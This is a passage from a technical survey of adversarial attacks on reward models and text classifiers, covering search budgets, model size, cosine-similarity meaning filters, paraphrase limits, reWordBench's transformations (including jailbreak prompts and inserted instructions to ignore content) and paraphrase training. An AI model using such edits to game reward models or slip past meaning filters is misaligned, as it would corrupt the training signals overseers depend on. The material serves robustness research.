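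This comparison can't show why the larger search did so much better. It tried more candidate texts at each step, but it also took four times as many steps, which both added search effort and loosened the edit limit by letting the passage move further from the original. A tester could separate the two effects by holding the permitted distance constant and varying only the number of candidates.

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues came close to that design in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024). Their gradient-guided attack adds ten tokens to the input and improves them each round, so running it longer doesn't make the edit larger. Even with the edit size fixed, success rates rose smoothly with the computation spent, both against ordinary models and against models trained to resist the attack. Their tasks included classifying preference data about harmlessness, which is close to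 what a reward model does.

How much extra searching raises the success rate depends on the edits available. In one comparison by Yoo and colleagues, a greedy search for synonym substitutions flipped a Yelp review classifier's prediction 39.5% of the time, using an average of 810 queries per review. A more elaborate search over the same substitutions used 25 times as many queries and succeeded 47.2% of the time. Switching the greedy search to a different synonym source, with one fewer constraint on meaning, raised its success rate to 93.2%. A likely explanation is that when each word has only a few permitted replacements, a simple search already finds most of the useful ones. String-level edits offer far more possibilities, particularly when the search can edit the same word repeatedly, so the success rate keeps rising for longer as the search continues.

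Two success rates are therefore only comparable if the searches behind them had similar budgets.

### Larger models are not reliably harder to flip

Tamber and colleagues ran the same attacks on three sizes of Skywork-Reward-V2, a family of reward models trained on 26 million preference pairs and, to the researchers' knowledge, not trained against attacks. The table's accuracy figures come from the developers' own report, *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), and measure how often the model prefers the better response on the RM-Bench benchmark. The other columns give the attack success rate, with mean steps in brackets.

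| Parameters | RM-Bench accuracy | String-level edits | Gradient-guided swaps | Masked-language-model swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 76.3% | 86.0% (198) | 86.3% (230) | 95.0% (111) |
| 3 billion | 81.1% | 57.3% (347) | 68.3% (308) | 89.7% (180) |
| 8 billion | 92.8% | 84.0% (215) | 88.0% (166) | 93.7% (118) |

Accuracy rises with size, but the middle model, with 3 billion parameters, is the hardest to flip under all three attacks. The largest is about as easy to flip as the smallest. When Tamber and colleagues inserted an unrelated sentence into the chosen response, the largest model also did worst, raising the score in 2.01% of cases, compared with 0.46% for the smallest. The 3-billion-parameter model's lead of about 27 percentage points on string-level edits is too large to attribute to chance in a sample of 300 responses. However, the comparison includes only one model of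 each size, and the largest comes from a different generation of Llama than the other two. The results rule out a dependable benefit from size in this family, but they don't establish that medium-sized models are best. Howe and colleagues also found no consistent benefit from size across their classification tasks.

The 3-billion-parameter Skywork model also took more steps to flip than the defended model of Tamber and colleagues under every attack, although both started from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Better preference data may have made it less sensitive to irrelevant edits. It may also have started with a wider gap between the scores of the chosen and rejected responses, which takes more steps to close even if each edit moves the score just as much. For example, if a model starts with a gap of 6 points and each edit narrows it by 0.1 points, the model flips after about 60 edits. A model with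 a gap of 2 points that narrows by 0.05 per edit flips after about 40, although each edit affects it half as much. Reporting the starting gap alongside the number of edits lets readers tell whether a model is less sensitive to edits or started with a wider gap.

The starting gap may also partly explain a result in *Preference Instability in Reward Models*, which attacked the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model with a much shorter search. In each of up to 15 rounds, GPT-4o reworded both responses at the five positions where the score was most sensitive, with instructions to preserve the meaning. This reversed 41.0% of the preferences the model initially got right on a set of harmlessness comparisons, and 63.1% on a set built from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions. The model had ranked only 28.4% of the TruthfulQA pairs correctly before any edit. If many of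 those pairs had a small score gap, changing a few words would have been enough to reverse them.

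## Filtering for meaning: how similarity is computed and where to set the threshold

Any edit limit loose enough to admit the harmless paraphrase of the tablet answer also admits the tenfold overdose. Testers therefore often add a meaning filter, which is supposed to tell the two apart. Most filters turn each text into a vector, a long list of numbers, and calculate the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

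cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The cosine is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The filter rejects an edited text whose cosine with the original is below the threshold τ. Some software uses angular similarity instead, which is 1 − θ/180 for an angle of θ degrees. In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) point out that TextFooler's official threshold of 0.841 is an angular similarity, equivalent to a cosine of 0.878. A tester who used 0.841 as a cosine would get a looser filter than intended.

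### Word vectors adjusted for synonymy

Word-substitution attacks can check each replacement word before comparing whole texts. Ordinary word vectors work poorly for this check because models learn them from surrounding words, and "good" and "bad" appear in similar sentences. Counter-fitting corrects this by moving the vectors of known synonyms closer together and those of known antonyms further apart. After a perfect correction, synonyms would have a cosine similarity of 1 and antonyms 0.

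TextFooler, which Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, looks up a word's 50 nearest neighbours among these corrected vectors and drops those with a low cosine similarity or a different part of speech. Jin and colleagues give the minimum cosine similarity as 0.7, but Morris and colleagues and Hauser and colleagues both list it as 0.5. Published TextFooler results may therefore come from filters of different strictness.

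Each word has a single vector, regardless of its meaning in the sentence. In one example from Morris and colleagues, a review that praised a "surprisingly romantic ride" ended up describing a "surprisingly sappy motorbike". Hauser and colleagues measured how much context matters by asking crowd workers to rate, from 1 to 7, whether a replacement preserves the meaning. Some workers saw only the two words and others saw an 11-word excerpt. TextFooler's replacements averaged 3.88 without context and 3.47 with it. An attack called PWWS takes synonyms from the dictionary database WordNet, which are often synonyms for a different sense of the word, and its average fell from 3.83 without context to 2.70 with it.

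### Sentence embeddings

A sentence encoder turns a whole text into one vector, called an embedding, so it can take context into account, but it can also give opposite statements similar vectors. Herel, Cisneros and Mikolov (2022), in *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks*, tested the Universal Sentence Encoder (USE), which many attacks rely on. "This movie is so good" had a cosine similarity of 0.90 with "This movie is so bad" and 0.89 with "This movie is so tasty". They attribute this to training tasks that involve predicting text from its context, which give antonyms similar vectors, as also happens with ordinary word vectors.

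Newer encoders have the same trouble with negation. Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, compared the sentence "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a paraphrase and with its negation. The negation scored higher than the paraphrase in eight of nine encoders and tied in the ninth. Cao then negated sentences from a benchmark of sentence pairs with human similarity ratings. Even among the pairs rated most similar, the negation was closer to the original than the paired sentence was in nearly 23% of cases. Among pairs rated one level lower, as roughly equivalent, the negation was closer about half the time.

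Encoders are also weak on numbers. Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025, *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*) gave 13 encoders questions such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?" and two answers that differed only in the figure, for example 20% and 5%. The correct answer's vector was closer to the question's in 54% of cases on average, compared with 50% for guessing. This task is harder than a filter's because it requires comparing a figure with a limit, so the result doesn't prove that "5 mg" and "50 mg" produce nearly identical vectors. But it gives little reason to trust an encoder to separate them.

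*Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, a 2026 audit of cosine thresholds, attributes much of the thresholds' failure to reject reversed statements to word overlap. People usually reverse a statement by adding or changing a word or two, while a faithful restatement replaces most of the words. In the audit's natural examples, reversals shared about 72% of their distinct words with the original, and restatements shared about 6%. The reversal moved the embedding less than the restatement did in all 180 comparisons. When the audit matched the pairs for word overlap, the reversal moved the embedding more in 29 of 36 comparisons, so encoders do not ignore negation.

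Perturbation attacks operate in the unmatched condition because they make small edits that leave most words in place. A threshold that accepts full paraphrases will therefore also accept most one-word edits that reverse the meaning. The matched results suggest a partial remedy: group edits by how many words they change, and set a separate threshold for each group.

Researchers have also tried to retrain the encoders. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) fine-tunes them on groups of three contrasting texts generated by a language model, so that negation and hedging move the vector further. *Focus On Facts* (2026) uses 83,689 passages, mostly of 50 to 500 words. Each comes with a rewrite that keeps the facts but may be five times as long, and a near-copy that changes one fact, such as a number or the direction of a cause. Training teaches the encoder to separate the rewrites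 from the near-copies, which a meaning filter for chatbot answers also needs to do.

Any of these encoders can miss edits in long responses. The model in *Focus On Facts* truncates inputs that exceed a maximum length, so an edit beyond the cutoff leaves the vector unchanged and receives a similarity score of 1. Testers should check their encoder's maximum against their longest responses.

### Token matching, entailment and language-model ratings

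BERTScore compares tokens instead of whole texts. It gives each token a vector that depends on its context, finds the most similar token in the other text, and averages these similarities. Doing this in both directions gives a precision and a recall, and the final score is usually their harmonic mean. According to *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (2020), BERTScore does better than sentence encoders on PAWS, a dataset of sentence pairs that share most of their words but may differ in meaning. Averaging is still a weakness, because an inserted "not" adds only one poor match to many good ones.

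Two-way entailment replaces the similarity score with a classifier's yes-or-no judgments on whether the edited text follows logically from the original and whether the original follows from the edited text. The filter accepts the edit only if both answers are yes. In principle, this handles the tablet answer well. The filter rejects "Take 50 mg once a day with food" because neither version follows from the other, and it rejects an edit that drops "with food" because the original instruction no longer follows from the edited one. But it would also reject the added advice to ask a pharmacist, since nothing in the original implies it, and it ignores tone and style, which reward models score.

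Small edits can also fool entailment classifiers. When Morris and colleagues used TextFooler against two of them, it succeeded on about 95% of examples, so a search that has to pass such a filter may just find edits that exploit its mistakes. Entailment questions that require numerical reasoning are also difficult. In *Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021), the best of ten models answered 52.06% of these questions correctly. Newer classifiers are probably better, but Jin and colleagues report that the texts in the two standard training sets average only 8 and 11 words, far shorter than most chatbot answers.

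The last option is to ask a language model how similar two texts are. A capable model should detect a changed dose or a missing "not", but its scale may have no fixed meaning. Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025), in *From Insight to Exploit*, found that Llama-3-70B rated dissimilar pairs 1 or 2 and similar pairs 6 or more, and never used 3, 4 or 5. They set its threshold at 6 and GPT-4o's at 7, where the edited texts seemed better. They based both thresholds on the models' scores and their own impressions, and did not calibrate them against human ratings.

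Llama-3-70B also gave high scores to edited texts that kept only fragments of the original, which appears to have distorted a comparison between two attacks. On one spam dataset, the simpler attack succeeded 75.42% of the time and the more elaborate one 61.28%, but many of the simpler attack's successes were such fragments. Sultana and colleagues recommend using GPT-4o as the rater instead.

### Long texts dilute an edit

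The same edit moves a long text's vector less than a short text's. A simple model shows why. Suppose a text has n words, each with a vector of length 1 at right angles to all the others, and the text's vector is their mean. An attack swaps k of the words for unrelated ones. The two texts then share n − k word vectors, so the dot product of their means is (n − k)/n². Each mean has length 1/√n, so the product of the lengths is 1/n, and

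cos = [(n − k)/n²] / (1/n) = (n − k)/n

A threshold of 0.98 therefore permits k ≤ 0.02n swaps. One swap in a 20-word text gives 0.95 and fails, while eight swaps in a 400-word text give exactly 0.98 and pass, even though eight words are enough to reverse several pieces of advice. In this model, the meaning filter is equivalent to a 2% limit on changed words and has the same faults as any percentage limit.

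The filter allows even more swaps when the replacements resemble the original words. If each new word has cosine c with the word it replaces, swapping k of n words gives a similarity of 1 − k(1 − c)/n. With c = 0.9, a threshold of 0.98 allows up to 4 swaps in 20 words and 80 in 400.

These formulas are an idealisation, because real encoders don't average unrelated word vectors. As a rough check, the table compares the similarity that the simple formula predicts with the value that Jin and colleagues measured using USE for TextFooler attacks on BERT.

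| Texts | Average words | Words changed | Predicted similarity | Measured similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-sentence film reviews | 20 | 16.7% | 0.83 | 0.65 |
| News summaries | 43 | 22.0% | 0.78 | 0.57 |
| Yelp reviews | 152 | 13.9% | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| IMDB film reviews | 215 | 6.1% | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| Articles from a fake-news dataset | 885 | 11.7% | 0.88 | 0.76 |

Similarity fell about twice as fast as the formula predicts, perhaps because TextFooler replaces the most influential words first and leaves words such as "the" alone. But the loss of similarity divided by the share of words changed stayed between 1.9 and 2.3, even though the longest texts were 44 times as long as the shortest. (For two older classifiers, it ranged from 1.6 to 3.1.) Changing around 100 words in an article reduced similarity less than changing three or four words in a one-sentence review, as dilution implies.

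A tester can avoid most of this dilution by comparing only a window of text around each edit. In an 11-word window, swapping one word for an unrelated one gives a cosine of 10/11, or about 0.91, whether the full response has 20 words or 400. The threshold must then be lower, since 0.98 would rule out every such swap. If the response contains several edits, the tester should use the lowest window score, because averaging the scores would reintroduce the dilution. A window can miss a conflict with the rest of the response, such as a changed dose that contradicts a later table, so it is still useful to check the whole text.

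### Similarity to the previous version

An attack that changes one word at a time can compare each new version with the original or with the version just before it. Hauser and colleagues found that TextFooler used the previous version, which lets the text drift from the original. If each version had a cosine of 0.878 with the one before it, an angle of 28.6 degrees, three steps in the same direction would add up to about 86 degrees and leave a cosine of only 0.07 with the original.

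They measured the effect on BERT classifiers for news topics and Yelp reviews, and also tried stricter thresholds.

| Minimum word cosine | Minimum sentence cosine | Compared with | Success, news | Success, Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | none | – | 88.79% | 91.40% |
| 0.5 | 0.878 | previous version | 84.99% | 90.47% |
| 0.5 | 0.878 | original | 24.95% | 49.22% |
| 0.7 | 0.85 | original | 22.52% | 42.59% |
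| 0.7 | 0.90 | original | 11.63% | 25.18% |
| 0.8 | 0.90 | original | 7.51% | 11.09% |

The sentence filter had almost no effect when it compared the new text with the previous version. Comparing it with the original instead, at the same threshold, cut the attack's success rate by 60 percentage points on news and 41 on Yelp. The choice of texts to compare can matter more than the threshold, so a report that gives only the threshold is incomplete.

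### Where 0.9 and 0.98 came from

Morris and colleagues carried out the best-known calibration of these thresholds. They began with successful examples from two attacks, TextFooler and GeneticAttack, which evolves a population of edited texts. Ten crowd workers saw each pair of texts with the differences highlighted and rated the claim that the changes preserved the original meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack 2.70, both below the minimum of 4 ("agree") that Morris and colleagues had proposed.

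They warn that people tend to call two texts "similar" when the texts share most of their words, even if the meanings differ, so asking about similarity makes word-substitution attacks seem to preserve meaning better than they do.

To find better thresholds, they first asked workers about pairs of words and chose a minimum cosine similarity of 0.9. They kept that word threshold fixed, generated examples at sentence thresholds from 0.95 to 0.99, and had workers rate 100 at each level. At 0.98, the workers agreed on average that the meaning was the same. The sentence encoder was a version of BERT fine-tuned for similarity, so the 0.98 threshold applies to that encoder, not to USE.

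They then ran TextFooler's search with these thresholds and a grammar checker, and named the result TFAdjusted. They also removed one constraint at a time to see which mattered most. All figures in the table are attack success rates.

| Dataset | TextFooler | TFAdjusted | Without sentence filter | Without word filter | Without grammar checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 85.0% | 13.9% | 45.0% | 87.1% | 15.0% |
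| Yelp reviews | 93.2% | 5.3% | 22.9% | 74.6% | 5.8% |
| Single-sentence film reviews | 86.6% | 10.6% | 28.7% | 52.9% | 11.6% |
| SNLI (entailment) | 94.5% | 7.2% | 31.2% | 69.8% | 9.0% |
| MNLI (entailment) | 95.1% | 14.8% | 44.4% | 82.7% | 15.4% |

Success fell by at least 71 percentage points on every dataset. The average meaning rating rose to 4.06 on IMDB, 3.94 on Yelp and 4.18 on the single-sentence reviews. (The MNLI figure for TFAdjusted is 14.3% in the paper's own table of removed constraints.)

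The word filter accounted for most of the drop in attack success. Without it, the sentence threshold of 0.98 still limited success to 52.9% on one-sentence reviews, but on IMDB, where reviews average 215 words, success was as high as for the original attack. Dilution would produce this pattern, although longer reviews also give an attack more words to choose from. The entailment datasets don't fit the pattern, because their texts are very short and their success rates are high, but they involve a different task.

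Earlier comparisons of search methods were also misleading because the attacks filtered words differently. Jin and colleagues reported a higher success rate for TextFooler than had been reported for GeneticAttack, but TextFooler accepted words with a cosine similarity as low as 0.5, while GeneticAttack required at least 0.75. Morris and colleagues ran both searches under identical constraints on single-sentence reviews. Under TextFooler's loose constraints, GeneticAttack's search succeeded 95.0% of the time and TextFooler's 91.1%. Under the strict constraints, GeneticAttack's search led by only 1.4 percentage points. Tightening the constraints lowered the success rate by more than 80 percentage points, compared with a difference of less than 4 between the searches.

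### What a strict threshold discards

A stricter filter also removes edits that people would accept, so the fall from 86.6% to 10.6% doesn't prove that nearly all the original successes were invalid. Hauser and colleagues criticise the thresholds of 0.9 and 0.98 for removing such edits. In their data, people were more likely to accept a replacement when either cosine was higher, but they also accepted some replacements well below the thresholds. Morris and colleagues set these thresholds where the average rating reached "agree", and an average can't separate the good edits from the bad ones on either side.

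Herel and colleagues provide data on both kinds of error. They ran TextFooler and TFAdjusted with three filters: USE, BERTScore and their own encoder, which averages the vectors of seven classifiers trained on labelled data. Five annotators then judged up to 100 successful examples from each combination of attack and filter. The table gives results for single-sentence film reviews, as a share of all attacked examples.

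| Filter | TextFooler: all successes | TextFooler: judged similar | TFAdjusted: all successes | TFAdjusted: judged similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USE | 96.4% | 41.5% | 0.3% | too few to judge |
| BERTScore | 92.7% | 38.9% | 5.7% | 5.1% |
| Their encoder | 89.0% | 61.4% | 12.6% | 11.8% |

The loose settings let in many bad edits, and the strict ones excluded most of the good edits along with the bad. With their encoder, the success rate under the strict setting was 12.6%, even though the looser search had found examples that passed human review for 61.4% of the texts. The human standard was fairly lenient, however. Annotators judged whether two texts had "similar meaning", the wording that Morris and colleagues warn against, and were told to ignore grammatical errors.

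These results favour a loose automatic filter followed by human review of the successful attacks, at least when the aim is to estimate how often valid attacks exist. A strict filter makes more sense when nobody will check the output, such as when a developer adds thousands of edited responses to a training set.

The choice of encoder also mattered a great deal, with attack success under the strict settings ranging from 0.3% to 12.6% against the same classifier on the same dataset. The new encoder gave "so good" and "so bad" a cosine of 0.63, a clear improvement over USE. But several of its component classifiers had learned to recognise sentiment or emotion, so it may not improve on USE when the changed words are doses or dates.

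### How many substitutions people accept

Later studies agree that many word-substitution attacks change the meaning, but their figures vary widely because they asked people different questions.

Hauser and colleagues used the strictest definition of a valid attack, which requires every replacement to preserve the meaning. In the 11-word excerpts, 24% of TextFooler's replacements scored above 5 out of 7, where 5 means "somewhat agree". Only 3% did for BAE, an attack that takes its replacements from a masked language model, even though BAE requires a sentence cosine similarity of at least 0.936. If each replacement is independently valid with probability p, an attack with i replacements is valid with probability pⁱ. For p = 0.24, that is about 6% for two replacements and 1.4% for three. Averaging over the number of words each attack changed, Hauser and colleagues estimated that 96% to 99%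 of successful attacks were invalid.

That estimate may be too harsh. If good replacements cluster in certain texts, the independence assumption makes fully valid attacks look rarer than they are. Hauser and colleagues argue instead that the estimate is generous, partly because people are less likely to accept a text with several changes.

*How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023) surveyed 378 people on more than 3,000 reviews of up to 50 words, including texts from nine attacks. Participants identified the original sentiment in 71.86% of the altered texts and 88.78% of the originals. For TextFooler they did so in 85.9%, which was not significantly different from the originals. But when participants compared both versions and rated how well the meaning survived, TextFooler averaged only 2.47 out of 4 and the nine attacks together averaged 2.11, close to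 the option "somehow". The two results can differ because a review can lose much of its meaning and still be clearly negative. The meaning ratings are more relevant to reward models, since an answer that has lost part of its content may well have become worse.

The same study casts doubt on automatic grammar checks. Participants noticed newly introduced errors in 40.6% of altered texts, while the grammar checker LanguageTool, which TFAdjusted relies on, found errors in only 17.7%.

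Wang and colleagues report that around 90% of the examples in their benchmark's first pool changed the meaning or misled annotators, but their breakdown supports a lower figure. Automatic rules removed 60–80% of the examples for failing to fool other models or changing more than 15% of the words. Of the remaining examples, about 30–40% were removed because annotators disagreed and another 20–30% because the label had changed. Annotators therefore rejected roughly half to two-thirds of the examples they saw.

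Better attack software may not solve the problem, because people also find it hard to fool a classifier while preserving a text's meaning. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), human writers tried to change a sentiment classifier's answer by replacing words, and succeeded about half the time. Other people judged that only 58% of the successful texts had kept their sentiment.

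### Thresholds for chatbot answers

The 0.98 threshold was calibrated with one encoder and one kind of edit, on reviews that average between 20 and 215 words. That calibration doesn't directly support using 0.98 on chatbot answers, which often run to several hundred words and may include lists, code or figures. The dilution formula suggests that 0.98 would be too loose for answers this long if the filter compares whole answers.

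Thresholds from different filters can't be ranked by size, because encoders score similarity differently. The benchmark reWordBench uses 0.7, which is not necessarily more permissive than a threshold of 0.98 with another encoder. Cao found that encoders in the E5 family gave cosines of at least 0.6 to pairs of sentences that people rated as dissimilar, while most other encoders gave such pairs between 0.2 and 0.8. A threshold of 0.7 would therefore reject many of these pairs with some encoders and hardly any with E5.

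A tester who wants a defensible threshold should therefore calibrate it on edits from the attack being tested, separately for each length range. The raters need to see the changed passage highlighted, because Hauser and colleagues suspect that people asked to compare two long documents won't bother with the details.

Raters also need control questions. In a trial by Hauser and colleagues, many workers agreed that replacing "good" with "bad" preserved the meaning, apparently because both words fit the sentence. Pairs of identical texts can also show how high the ratings can go. In *A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2020), workers gave identical news texts a similarity rating of 4.96 out of 5, but identical IMDB reviews only 4.13. The IMDB rating of 4.06 for TFAdjusted came from a different question and different workers, but it may be close to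 the highest score such long texts can get.

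## Rewriting the whole response: limits on paraphrase and style

A paraphrase attack rewrites every sentence of a response, which pushes the edit count close to its maximum whether or not the meaning changes. Suppose a user asks where to put a fern, and the chatbot answers, "Keep the fern out of direct sun." The table gives three possible rewrites.

| Rewrite | Word-level edit distance | Advice |
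|---|---|---|
| "Ferns do best in a shady spot." | 7 | The same |
| "Ferns do best in a sunny spot." | 7 | The opposite |
| "My brother sold his car last week." | 7 | None |

The original has seven words and shares none with any of the three rewrites, so a limit of six words excludes them all and a limit of seven admits them all. Longer texts share common words such as "the", so their distances vary more, but that variation still has little to do with the advice.

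### What testers limit instead

Language models now write most paraphrases, so the first control is the prompt. Wu and colleagues asked Llama-3-70B-Instruct to maintain the style and leave the meaning completely unchanged. Tamber and colleagues, who used paraphrases for training, also told their paraphraser to preserve any errors in the original. This matters for attacks on rejected responses because a language model may correct a flawed answer while rewriting it, which should raise the score. These instructions don't filter out paraphrases that violate them.

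A similarity threshold can, although sentence encoders often miss a contrast such as "shady" and "sunny".

A third control caps the number of rewrites allowed per attack. Suppose the scores of equally good paraphrases of one response are normally distributed with standard deviation σ. On average, the highest of 8 scores is about 1.4σ above the mean, and the highest of 256 is about 2.8σ above it. The larger search finds a higher score even though its paraphrases are no further from the original.

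Finally, a length band keeps the rewrite within, say, 10% of the original length. Without one, a paraphrase test partly measures whether the reward model favours long answers, a bias that can come from its training data. In one of Wu and colleagues' published examples, the prompt is a request for two ocean animals. The chosen response, "Dolphin and shark", still has three words after paraphrasing, but the rejected response grows from 8 words to 14. A model that favours length would raise the rejected response's score relative to the chosen one's, even if it ignored every other change.

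Wu and colleagues don't describe a limit on how much these paraphrases could differ in length from the originals, but they used a length limit in a different experiment, where a language model compared answers from two chatbots. They kept only pairs whose lengths differed by at most three tokens, which left between 100 and 250 pairs in each setting from roughly 3,000 prompts. A paraphrase test can lose less data because the tester can ask for another rewrite when the first is too long.

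### How reWordBench alters its examples

reWordBench starts from RewardBench, a benchmark in which each prompt has a better and a worse response, and applies 28 transformations. Wu and colleagues designed them without reference to any particular reward model and did not search for the most damaging version.

| Group | Number | Transformations |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled | 9 | Adding quotation marks, spaces around punctuation, a random Twitter handle, a random web address or empty phrases such as "and true is true"; inserting the chosen response before or after the prompt with an instruction to ignore it; writing the prompt in one of two simple ciphers |
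| Naturalistic | 10 | Paraphrase; translation into Spanish and back; conversion to speech and back; look-alike letters; five kinds of typo; deleting a word |
| Domain-targeted | 9 | Four changes to Python code, such as shortening it or adding misleading comments; swapping the format of right and wrong maths answers; four jailbreak prompts, which try to talk a model out of refusing harmful requests |

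The typo transformations change a fixed share of words. One swaps two neighbouring characters in 50% of words. The other four each change one character in 30% of words, by inserting a character, deleting one, replacing one with any letter, or replacing one with a character from a neighbouring key. In a 200-word response, that means about 60 single-character edits, or 100 swaps, which can count as 200 edits under ordinary edit distance. Both figures are far above the limits of 10 or 20 characters common in character attacks.

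Wu and colleagues applied the similarity threshold of 0.7, measured with the Universal Sentence Encoder, only to back-translation, back-transcription (converting text to speech and back) and word deletion. When a text scored below the threshold, they generated another. In the rare cases where ten attempts failed, they excluded the example.

Wu and colleagues set no similarity threshold for paraphrases, so the only controls were the instruction and what they call small-scale manual checks. The threshold also does little to control word deletion in a long response, where removing a "not" can leave the similarity score almost unchanged because the rest of the text is the same.

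The main measure is the drop in ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which the model scores the better response higher. This drop is a net figure, so if an alteration turns 12% of pairs from right to wrong and 8% from wrong to right, accuracy falls by only 4 points although 20% of the rankings changed. Wu and colleagues also found transformations that barely affected accuracy but changed the scores a great deal.

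The tests covered ten leading models, seven that output a score and three that generate a verdict on two responses. The scoring model with the highest original accuracy lost first place under 18 of the 28 transformations.

In RewardBench's maths problems, the correct solution always puts the final answer in a LaTeX box, while the wrong one puts it under a heading. Swapping only these formats lowered the accuracy of Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B from 95% to 73%. The model had apparently learned to associate the box with correct answers, which a test restricted to synonyms or typos would not have revealed.

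### Whether paraphrase exposes more brittleness

Wu and colleagues also trained their own reward model and reported its accuracy drop for paraphrase separately from its average drop for all other transformations.

| Category | Original accuracy | Drop after paraphrase | Drop after other transformations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat (open-ended conversation) | 93.6% | 5.0 points | 15.9 points |
| Chat Hard (subtler differences) | 70.6% | 6.6 points | 17.1 points |
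| Safety (when to refuse) | 84.6% | 11.8 points | 9.1 points |
| Reasoning (code and maths) | 86.6% | 4.9 points | 21.9 points |

Outside Safety, the other transformations cost between 2.6 and 4.5 times as much accuracy as paraphrase. It would be easy to conclude that small edits expose more brittleness than full rewrites, but many of the other transformations aren't small edits. They include prompts written in cipher and good code labelled as bad, and a few severe cases can dominate the average. The cipher Rot-2, for example, lowered the accuracy of one leading model, GRM-Llama3-8B, by 73 points. In Chat, where 18 other transformations apply, one drop of that size would add about 4 points to the average. (The published Rot-2 prompt also describes the cipher incorrectly, as a shift of 13 letters instead of 2.)

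The Safety result could have several causes. One jailbreak prompt raised the accuracy of seven of the ten leading models, and if it had a similar effect on this model, it would have reduced the model's average drop for the other transformations. The paraphraser may also have returned a refusal instead of rewriting some harmful responses. The worse response would then have closely resembled the better one, and no similarity threshold was in place to catch the substitution. Wu and colleagues don't report whether this happened, but anyone who paraphrases harmful text with a safety-trained model should check for it.

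The Reasoning figure for paraphrase is also uncertain, because the paper's appendix excludes maths and code from paraphrasing, yet these make up the whole category. The overall drop in Reasoning was 20.7 points. If w is the share of paraphrased examples, with a drop of 4.9 points for these and 21.9 for the rest, then 4.9w + 21.9(1 − w) = 20.7, so w ≈ 0.07. The average therefore seems to include some paraphrased examples despite the exclusion.

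Comparing paraphrase with other naturalistic changes is more informative, because they apply to the same kinds of text. The table gives the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, for six leading models. A negative number means accuracy rose.

| Model | Paraphrase | Back-translation | Neighbouring-key typos | One word deleted | Look-alike letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 16 | 15 | 4 | 2 | 32 |
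| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 11 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 25 |
| QRM-Llama3.1-8B | 10 | 5 | −6 | −1 | 20 |
| internlm2-20b-reward | 8 | 14 | 7 | 3 | 35 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 15 | 13 | 17 | 4 | 20 |
| Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-70B | 10 | 13 | 2 | 1 | 32 |

For five of the six models, paraphrasing reduced accuracy more than adding typos to 30% of words did. A tester who tried only typos could conclude that URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B was perfectly stable, although its accuracy fell 11 points under paraphrase. Replacing letters with look-alikes caused the largest drops, even though the text looks the same to a reader. The number of edits and their visibility are both poor predictors of how much accuracy a model loses.

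However, the paraphrase drops may overstate brittleness. One language model rewrote both responses, and it probably made them sound more alike even though it was told to keep the style. If people had preferred the chosen response partly for its style, the paraphrased pair would be closer in quality, and some changes in the reward model's preference would be reasonable. Scattered typos preserve more of the stylistic difference. People would need to compare the two paraphrased responses to determine how much of the drop is error.

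### The dispute over training on paraphrases

Wu and colleagues tried to make their reward model more stable by training it to give a response and its paraphrase similar scores. For each response y with target score s and paraphrase y′, training minimised

(R(x, y) − s)² + α(R(x, y) − R(x, y′))²

The first term penalises errors in the score, and the second penalises any difference between the scores of the two versions. The table compares the standard model with one trained on this objective, with α set to 10.

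| Category | Original accuracy: standard | Original accuracy: paraphrase-trained | Accuracy after transformations: standard | Accuracy after transformations: paraphrase-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 90.5% | 78.3% | 82.6% |
| Chat Hard | 70.6% | 66.4% | 54.1% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 78.9% | 75.3% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 84.9% | 65.9% | 69.1% |

The benefit carried over to transformations other than paraphrase, which the model had not seen in training. On these, the drop shrank from 15.9 to 8.3 points in Chat and from 17.1 to 8.9 in Chat Hard. Adding the paraphrases as ordinary training examples, with the same target score as the original, helped less and left a drop of 12.7 points in Chat.

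These smaller drops overstate the improvement, because the paraphrase-trained model was also less accurate on unaltered examples. In Chat Hard, the overall drop shrank by about 8 points, but accuracy after the transformations rose by only 3.6 points; the rest came from a 4.2-point loss on unaltered examples. In Safety, the model was less accurate both before and after the transformations, which Wu and colleagues suggest is because their training data contained no explicit safety examples. They also argue that accuracy on transformed text is the better guide to quality, since a model can score well on the original benchmark by overfitting to it. By that standard, three of the four categories improved.

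The effect on paraphrases themselves varied by category. The drop shrank from 5.0 to 1.4 points in Chat and from 11.8 to 3.9 in Safety, but it barely changed in Chat Hard (6.6 to 6.4) and grew slightly in Reasoning (4.9 to 5.5).

Tamber and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion. They also penalised the squared difference between the scores of a response and its paraphrase, using three penalty strengths. They then attacked the resulting reward models with a long search. The table gives attack success rates, with mean steps in brackets.

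| Paraphrase training | String-level edits | Gradient-guided token swaps | Masked-language-model swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.3% (97.9) | 95.3% (93.8) | 99.3% (48.6) |
| Weak | 86.3% (158) | 93.0% (124) | 97.7% (59.8) |
| Medium | 92.7% (128) | 94.0% (118) | 98.7% (61.3) |
| Strong | 92.3% (121) | 96.0% (91.0) | 98.7% (53.5) |

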